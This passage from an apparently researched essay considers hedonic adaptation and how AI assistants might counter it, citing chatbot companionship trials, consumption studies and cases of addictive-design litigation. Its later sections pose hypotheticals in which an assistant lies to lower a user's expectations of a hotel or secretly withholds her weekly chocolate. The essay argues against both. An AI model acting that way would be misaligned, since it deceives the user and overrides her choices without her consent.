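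Kirk and colleagues consider the last pattern a possible early sign of dependence. About one more person showed it for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Among people who also discussed personal matters, it was one more for every 11.

The evidence for wanting is less direct than the evidence for liking. Participants had agreed to talk to the model every weekday, so how often they used it doesn't measure how much they wanted to. Kirk and colleagues instead measured wanting by participants' sadness when conversations ended, but most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model. The researchers therefore also tested behaviour by letting people spend a little extra time saying goodbye. Overall, 44 per cent did, and the odds were twice as high as after a single conversation. But people did not say goodbye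 to the relationship-seeking models significantly more often than to the relationship-avoiding ones, and some may just have been polite.

Kirk and colleagues also point out that growing attachment and fading excitement are not necessarily a bad sign. In good human relationships, the novelty also wears off while the attachment deepens, and people benefit from that attachment. They were worried because people felt less understood as the weeks went by and were no healthier at the end. That concern is fair, but four weeks is a short time for a friendship to improve anyone's health, and people also felt less and less understood by the cold models. The trial is better evidence that the warm chatbots did no measurable good than that they did harm.

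### Longer studies of AI companions

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen to use Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using it. Those who had used it most intensively at the start were more likely to have continued, and they later used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves. If novelty had been the main attraction, these users might have tired of it first.

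Sustained use was associated with lower wellbeing, mainly because heavier users spent less time with other people in person. The associations were small, and participants chose whether to use the service, so loneliness may have led them both to use the chatbot and to see less of other people. Almost two thirds of the original participants did not answer the second survey. Zhang and colleagues found that use can last for a year, but they did not track how much people enjoyed each conversation, so their results do not show whether the enjoyment lasts as long.

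*Interpersonalized Affordances* (Eom and Renner, 2026) reports interviews with 20 users recruited from Reddit forums about AI companions, which suggest that people's use changes in very different ways. One user first asked for a cookie recipe and ended up relying on several chatbots for emotional support. Another used a companion much less after getting married but still liked to check on it occasionally. A third analysed social situations with a chatbot every day for six months, then deleted it after learning to do this alone. This user compared the experience to successful therapy, but a service that tracked only engagement would record it as a failure. The accounts are users' own recollections, and enthusiasts who post on such forums are unlikely to be typical.

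Other trials have found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week study in which students who used a companion designed to support wellbeing improved more than students who did not get the app. This result may differ from Kirk and colleagues' because the comparison group had no app, whereas everyone in the British trial talked to some version of the same model. The designs also had different aims, since Kirk and colleagues varied how much the chatbot tried to build a relationship with the user and did not build it as therapy. The same review describes an experiment in which texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

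### Training on first impressions

Developers usually train chatbots partly on people's judgements of single conversations, which can miss how a model's appeal fades with use. In Kirk and colleagues' data, relationship-seeking models were rated 11 points more engaging after one conversation, but their lead averaged 7.4 points over the month and was down to 4 by the last session. A developer who relied on the first rating would therefore have overestimated the lasting appeal almost threefold. Helpfulness ratings did not fade, but they gave the developer no reason to prefer either kind of model.

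In Dynamic Reward MDP terms, this kind of training pursues the myopic objective, because it counts only the user's evaluation at the time. It measures *c* − *h* while *h* still reflects whatever she used before. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence that earlier experience matters. They had 110 users of AI companions talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first, people saw it differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. Ratings from the first conversation alone would have captured a difference that later began to shrink.

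Kirk and colleagues suggest that training on immediate reactions may help explain why current models are so sociable and flattering. They had another model score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a steering strength of about 0.28, not far below the strength at which people became most attached.

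Waiting a month before collecting ratings would correct the overestimate, but a month of usage data might not. A developer who counted how many people came back, or how many said they would miss the chatbot, would be measuring wanting. By those measures, the relationship-seeking models would look better at the end of the trial than their ratings justified.

### Courts and regulators

Several courts and regulators acted on addictive design in 2026. On 25 March, a day after a verdict in New Mexico, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The plaintiff, by then a young woman, said she had become addicted to the platforms as a child. A judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found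 it to blame* (2026) reported Meta's appeal in July. In October, Meta settled with another plaintiff, a teenager, during her trial (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026).

The largest case ended in August, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 US states. The proposed changes for children on Instagram and Facebook include a hard cap on daily use, enforced pauses, no push notifications during school hours and limits on displays such as "like" counts (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

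The European Commission has made two preliminary findings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The first, in February, concerned features such as infinite scroll, which the Commission said could put people into "autopilot mode". The second, in November, concerned repeated harmful content. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" and could be fined up to 6 per cent of its parent company's global turnover.

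The science behind these cases is still disputed. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts reject the idea of social media addiction that the American verdicts rest on, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers presented editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects. A verdict also settles only one person's claim and cannot show how often the same design harms others.

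Most of these measures limit how long or how automatically people use an app. They would help someone whose habits keep her scrolling after she has stopped enjoying it. Their effect on escalation is harder to predict. In the baseline model, a pause lowers the viewer's baseline, so weaker videos can please her. But the pause also makes the next video more enjoyable, so she may return more eager to watch than before.

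## What an assistant may do about adaptation

An assistant needs more permission for some ways of countering adaptation than for others, because they differ in how well they work and how much they change the person. A listener might ask her music service for a pause so that she can enjoy her album more, whereas Meta agreed to enforce pauses so that children would spend less time on its apps. The music service could also vary what she hears, point out details she has missed, or change what she expects. A drug might one day stop her brain from adapting at all.

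### Breaks and pacing

*Give It Up* (Quoidbach and Dunn, 2013) describes an experiment in which Nelson and Meyvis (2008) gave people a three-minute massage. Those whose massage stopped for 20 seconds in the middle rated it more highly, and would have paid more to repeat it, than those who had no break. The break presumably let some of their adaptation wear off.

Nelson, Meyvis and Galak (2009), in *Enhancing the Television‐Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*, argued that advertisements make watching television more enjoyable. *Commercials make TV more enjoyable*, an article in Maclean's, describes one of their studies, in which 87 students watched an episode of the sitcom *Taxi*, half of them with advertisements. Those who saw the advertisements preferred *Taxi* to another sitcom, *Happy Days*, and the rest preferred *Happy Days*.

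This finding did not replicate. FORRT's *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*, an entry in a database of replications, records a 2019 attempt by Leahy and colleagues that found no difference among 380 people. After they added participants, for a total of 1,125, they found a significant difference in the opposite direction. Nelson and colleagues had reported that interruptions did not help with programmes people don't adapt to, which may often include stories that keep changing. The replication did not test the massage, which is more monotonous. Experimental History's *The Five Tools of Hedonic Design* still recommends commercial breaks, and an assistant trained on such advice might interrupt people's films for no benefit.

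Quoidbach and Dunn tested a longer break. Students ate a piece of chocolate in the laboratory and returned a week later to eat another. In between, some gave up chocolate, some received about two pounds of it and were told to eat as much as they comfortably could, and some received no instructions. A savouring score combined the students' own answers with an observer's rating of how much they seemed to enjoy the chocolate.

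| | Gave it up | No instructions | Given two pounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who finished | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Days on which they ate chocolate | 0.2 | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| Change in savouring (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.33 | −0.75 | −0.85 |
| Change in mood after eating (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.15 | −0.35 | −0.38 |

Neither increase was statistically significant, so giving up chocolate seems to have prevented a decline in enjoyment rather than increased it. The students without instructions ate chocolate on about half as many days as those with two pounds of it, yet their enjoyment fell almost as much. Quoidbach and Dunn suggest this is because chocolate is easy to get anyway, but the students may also have tired of the laboratory task.

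Abstaining also had a downside. Seven of the 23 students who had to give up chocolate never came back, compared with two of the other 41. Quoidbach and Dunn did not measure anyone's mood during the week, so they could not tell whether one better piece of chocolate made up for seven days without any. In the original baseline model it would not, because the disappointment of going without cancels the later gain.

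People may also consume things too fast when left to themselves. Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2013), in *Slow Down! Insensitivity to Rate of Consumption Leads to Avoidable Satiation*, found that people who chose their own pace enjoyed a snack or a video game less than people who had to go more slowly. Those who chose their own pace had not realised that longer breaks would keep them from getting tired of it. This is the best evidence for letting an assistant set the pace, since people who don't know that breaks would help are unlikely to ask for them.

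The right length of break depends on what the assistant is trying to increase. Suppose the album is worth 8 to the listener and has its own baseline. Each play moves the baseline halfway to 8, and each day of rest moves it halfway back to 4. She listens to other records on the rest days and doesn't mind the wait. The table shows the settled pattern.

| The album plays | Pleasure per play | Total over 12 days |
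|---|---|---|
| every day | 0 | 0 |
| every second day | 2.67 | 16.0 |
| every third day | 3.43 | 13.7 |
| every fourth day | 3.73 | 11.2 |

She enjoys each play more after a longer break, but after the first day of rest she loses more enjoyment from missed plays than she gains. A service that relied on her ratings after each play would therefore keep the album from her for too long. Recovery can also be much slower, as with the favourite chorus Redden describes. And some people's enjoyment stays flat, according to *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline*, so they would miss plays during a break without enjoying later ones more.

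### Variety and appreciation

An assistant can also vary an experience instead of interrupting it. *Is variety the spice of life?* describes an experiment in which people heard 45 seconds of a favourite song 15 times in quick succession and enjoyed it clearly less after the sixth. It also notes that people in other studies seem content with repetition, and suggests this is because those studies usually leave a day or a week between occasions. If so, a listener needs variety more within an evening than from one week to the next.

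Sheldon and Lyubomirsky (2012), in *The Challenge of Staying Happier*, studied changes in people's lives, such as a new relationship or a better job. They propose that the happiness from such a change fades because the change produces fewer good feelings and the person comes to want more. Someone who loses weight may still enjoy a better social life a year later, but by then she regards it as normal and wants to be even more popular. Variety should slow both processes, and appreciation should keep her from wanting more.

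Sheldon and Lyubomirsky tested this on 481 students, who answered questions three times over 12 weeks. In the second round, the students named the best change of the previous six weeks. By the third, their good feelings about it had fallen from 3.98 to 3.56 on a five-point scale, and their appreciation of it from 4.12 to 3.51. The relationships among the answers fitted the model well. But the researchers measured variety partly by asking how surprising the experiences still were, and they call appreciation "the psychological opposite of adaptation". Both measures therefore overlap with the adaptation they are meant to explain, and the results may mainly reflect that overlap.

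In a ten-week experiment that Sheldon and Lyubomirsky mention, people randomly assigned to vary their acts of kindness kept more of the resulting happiness than people who repeated the same acts. An assistant could easily apply this, for example by suggesting a different way to help a neighbour each week. Buying more things is less promising. *Does variety in hedonic spending improve happiness?* (Gladstone, Ruberton and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier research found only a small and inconsistent link between spending on pleasures and wellbeing.

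### Attention

People can sometimes recover a pleasure by paying attention to it as if it were new. In *Unconventional consumption methods and enjoying things consumed* (2019), O'Brien and Smith had 68 people (Live Science, *Why You Should Eat Popcorn with Chopsticks*) eat popcorn one piece at a time, with either their fingers or chopsticks. Those with chopsticks enjoyed the popcorn more. In another of their experiments, 300 people rated drinking water in odd ways, such as from a martini glass or an envelope, and again found it more fun (Quartz, *New research into boredom makes a case for eating popcorn with chopsticks*).

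O'Brien (2026) reports in *Bored?*, a review of his own laboratory's work, that the chopsticks no longer made a difference by the second round of popcorn. Strange methods that broke people's concentration did not help even the first time. An assistant could suggest that the listener hear her album in the dark or follow only the bass line, but each suggestion might work only once.

The purpose people see in an activity may have a longer effect. O'Brien and Kassirer gave people $5 a day for five days to spend in the same way every day, either on themselves or on someone else. Many bought the same coffee or put the money in the same tip jar. Those who spent the money on someone else stayed happy with the spending for longer. People also tired of a game more slowly when their winnings went to a charity they had chosen.

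Attention can reduce an appetite as well as renew it. In research that FORRT's *Thought for Food* lists as successfully replicated, people who imagined eating a food then ate less of it. An assistant that described tonight's dessert all afternoon might make its owner want less of it.

### Expectations

O'Brien also stopped visitors as they left a museum exhibit on genetics. Some predicted how much they would enjoy seeing it again right away, while others did see it again. The second visit was less dull than predicted, probably because the repeat visitors noticed things they had missed, which nobody can imagine in advance.

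Projection bias leads people to underestimate how far they will adapt. A car buyer, for example, imagines the next few years with her present excitement. People can also overestimate adaptation, as when a museum visitor imagines seeing again only what she remembers. An assistant should therefore not correct everyone's forecasts in the same direction. It might warn the car buyer that the pleasure will fade, and tell someone replaying a familiar album that she has probably not heard everything in it.

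Reminding people that something will end can help too. Quoidbach and Dunn cite a study by Kurtz in which students near graduation wrote about how little time they had left at university. Over the next two weeks they took part in more college activities and became happier than students who wrote about having plenty of time.

An assistant could also lower expectations by lying. A guest who expects an 8 and arrives at a hotel worth 8 feels nothing special, but if her assistant had told her to expect a 4, she would feel 4 units of pleasure. This would work until she found out, and then she would stop believing the assistant's descriptions of hotels.

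### Tolerance to painkillers

Doctors who prescribe opioids for pain already manage a kind of adaptation, called tolerance. When a dose stops working, they first look for another cause, such as a growing tumour, because worsening disease and tolerance can feel the same to the patient. They may then raise the dose, add a different kind of painkiller, or switch to another opioid. Tolerance to one opioid carries over only partly to another, so the new drug may work at a lower dose than a standard conversion suggests. Doctors usually start below the converted dose for safety.

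Raising the dose has limits because the patient can become tolerant to the new dose too, and the risk of overdose rises. Opioids can make some patients more sensitive to pain, in which case a lower dose may help more than a higher one. For long-term pain, doctors often aim to help the patient work, sleep and walk, and accept that some of the pain will remain.

Tolerance to the side effects of opioids is welcome. Nausea and drowsiness often ease within days or weeks, and patients who have taken opioids for some time can survive doses that would stop a new patient's breathing. Constipation hardly improves, so doctors often prescribe a laxative from the start. A treatment that prevented every kind of tolerance would preserve the pain relief, but also the nausea and the danger to breathing. It would have to prevent tolerance to the pain relief alone. A drug against habituation in marriage would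 have to be just as selective, or it would also keep a husband's snoring as annoying to his wife as it was on the first night.

An assistant must not apply a general rule about breaks to drugs. Breaks are harmless with chocolate but can kill people who take opioids, because tolerance fades during a break and someone who then goes back to her old dose may stop breathing.

### Surroundings before minds

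Yudkowsky's usual rule is to consider changing people's surroundings before changing their minds. For adaptation, this would mean improving people's lives fast enough to stay ahead of it. He asks how long that could last, using a deliberately absurd example in which someone has the best orgasm of her life every year, each one 10 per cent better than the last. He guesses that an orgasm now releases a microgram of the relevant brain chemicals, and assumes that more pleasure needs proportionally more of them. At about 10⁴⁷ times that amount, the chemicals would collapse into a black hole. Growth of 10 per cent a year would reach that point in about 1,135 years.

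A redesigned brain could store pleasure as a number. An ordinary 64-bit format goes up to about 10³⁰⁸, which would allow nearly 7,500 years of improvement, but Yudkowsky does not know whether a larger number would feel any better.

The limit arrives so soon because the gains are percentages. Yudkowsky takes percentages seriously because people tend to notice proportional differences, so the more they have, the larger a gain must be for them to notice it. In the baseline model, however, a fixed improvement each period is enough to keep pleasure steady, as it was for the video app. Yudkowsky notes that growth by fixed amounts could continue for vastly longer. If breaks and variety are enough to keep pleasure steady, things may not have to improve at all.

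Yudkowsky also makes an exception to his rule. If people inherit a happiness set point that no change in their surroundings can shift for long, he would delete that mechanism "without a qualm". One reader objected that a low set point made them create things. This disagreement is about the set point, which Pearce would raise. Yudkowsky is much more hesitant about removing the fading itself.

The rule is a sensible default because people can usually undo a change to their surroundings, such as a playlist, more easily than a change to their brain. But surroundings also change minds. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, relationship-seeking chatbots made people more attached within a month through conversation alone.

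### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran would limit an AI by its effects on the person, whatever means it uses. Besides reflective endorsement, they propose four constraints:

- The system should not set a person's momentary wants too much at odds with her goals, commitments and values.
- It should not change her preferences too much or too fast.
- It should not increase the factual errors on which her preferences depend.
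- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The constraint on factual errors rules out lying about the hotel. The limit on change is harder to apply to adaptation. At each step, Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between the preferences the person has with the system and those she would have had under some comparison policy. That distance and its sum over time must each stay below a limit.

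Suppose a wife's love for her husband, which we can treat as part of her preferences, is 10 now and will be 8, 6 and 4 over the next three years if nobody intervenes. If an assistant helps her keep it at 10, its distances from those levels are 2, 4 and 6, which add up to 12. If the limit on the sum is 10, the assistant breaks it in the third year, although her feelings have stayed the same. If the assistant lets her love fade, the sum is zero. So when the constraint uses no intervention as the comparison, it favours leaving an adapting person alone over keeping her as she is now.

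Kanwal and Tran do not insist on using no intervention as the baseline, and they concede that it fails in cases such as addiction, where a person's existing course is harmful. For a teaching system, they suggest a comparison with a human tutor. Similarly, the designer of a system that advises on marriage might compare it with a good couples therapist. They also think the requirements should grow with a system's influence, which would mean fewer checks for a system that picks playlists than for a companion someone talks to every day.

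### A playlist that spaces favourites

The listener turns on a setting called "keep my favourites fresh". The service now leaves a few days between plays of her album, but she can still search for it and play it whenever she likes.

A listener who turns on a music service's setting for breaks from albums has consented to them, provided that the setting explains what it does. If she turns it off, she has lost only a few plays. Her later approval is also good evidence, because a few days without an album will hardly change her standards for judging the service. The service should still ask her about the whole month, because relying on ratings of single plays would make the breaks too long.

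The main risk is that the company will use the setting to keep her subscribed rather than to increase her enjoyment. Those goals may require different schedules, and she can't see which one the service is following. The company should tell her, and the service should drop the schedule if her enjoyment doesn't increase.

### A treat withheld unasked

A woman's household assistant orders her groceries, including a bar of good chocolate every week. It calculates that she would enjoy the chocolate more if she had it less often, so it starts ordering the bar only every other week, without telling her.

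The calculation could be right. Galak and colleagues found that people enjoyed things more when someone else set a slower pace. But their participants had volunteered for an experiment, and in the chocolate study many volunteers who had to abstain dropped out. She hasn't agreed to anything, and the assistant doesn't know whether she eats the chocolate herself or gives it to her mother. Going without also may not make her want it less. In an experiment by Mead and Patrick, people who put off a temptation until an unspecified later time wanted it less and had less of it over the next week, but not when the researchers imposed the delay.

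The assistant can easily order the chocolate again, but she won't ask it to if she thinks the shop has run out. Her approval also means little, because she doesn't know what she is approving. She may say that the chocolate has been especially good lately and give the assistant top marks. If she learned the truth, she might be angry even though she had enjoyed herself more.

The assistant could ask whether she would like it to space out her treats. Many people happily accept limits they know about. Experimental History gives the example of Wordle, a word game that offers one puzzle a day. Players know the limit, and anyone who dislikes it can play something else.

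### A drug that ends habituation to a spouse

Suppose the wife who wishes she were still as deeply in love as before hears of a drug that would stop her from getting used to her husband. She asks her assistant whether to take it.

She can consent if she understands the effects and nobody is pressuring her. The assistant may explain the evidence and help her find a doctor, but it should not push her to take the drug, and it certainly should not give it to her secretly. Her husband may not want her delight in him to depend on a prescription. That is a reason for her to talk to him, but not to let him decide for her.

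Whether she could reverse the change would depend on the drug. Her old feelings might return gradually when she stopped taking it. But if her brain had built up an opposing reaction, as Solomon and Corbit's theory would predict, she might feel worse about him for a while than if she had never taken it. The drug might also take away her wish to stop, which would make the change irreversible in practice even if stopping would undo it.

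Her later approval would be weak evidence, because a woman newly in love with her husband will probably be glad that she is. Regret would be stronger evidence, since she would be objecting in spite of the drug. A careful trial would therefore be short, with an end date and enough time afterward for the effects to wear off. She could compare her answers from before, during and after, and a friend could tell her whether she had begun to overlook things.

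She would need that friend most if her husband started to treat her badly. She could still notice cruelty if a drug only stopped familiarity from dulling her pleasure. But a drug that kept her delighted whatever he did could keep her in a dangerous marriage, and consenting beforehand would not make that safe.

### Where the three views differ

| Case | Preference view | Defect view | Changing-state view |
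|---|---|---|---|
| Spaced playlist | Gives her the variety she wants | Preserves her pleasure | Lets each record recover |
| Withheld treat | Offers little, because she can stop when she tires of it | Offers more pleasure | May help, if she would rather wait |
| Drug | Removes a reaction she values | Removes a fault | Helps if she wants her feelings to last |

All three views justify the playlist, and they lead to different actions only if it fails. If she still finds the album dull after a month's break, a service built on the preference view will stop trying to revive it, one built on the defect view will try another way, and one built on the changing-state view will ask whether she still cares about it.

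None of the views permits the assistant to secretly withhold the chocolate. The defect view comes closest because it counts the extra pleasure as a benefit, but she could benefit without having agreed to it. Designers who hold any of these views need a separate rule about consent, since an assistant could also secretly impose variety on someone.

The views differ on the drug. A defender of the preference view has to explain why the wife is asking for it, perhaps by saying that she values her marriage more than the fading. A defender of the defect view would support the drug as long as her love still responds to how her husband behaves. On the changing-state view, the choice depends on her wish, but that wish may also adapt, so the assistant could ask her now whether she wants to be asked again in ten years.
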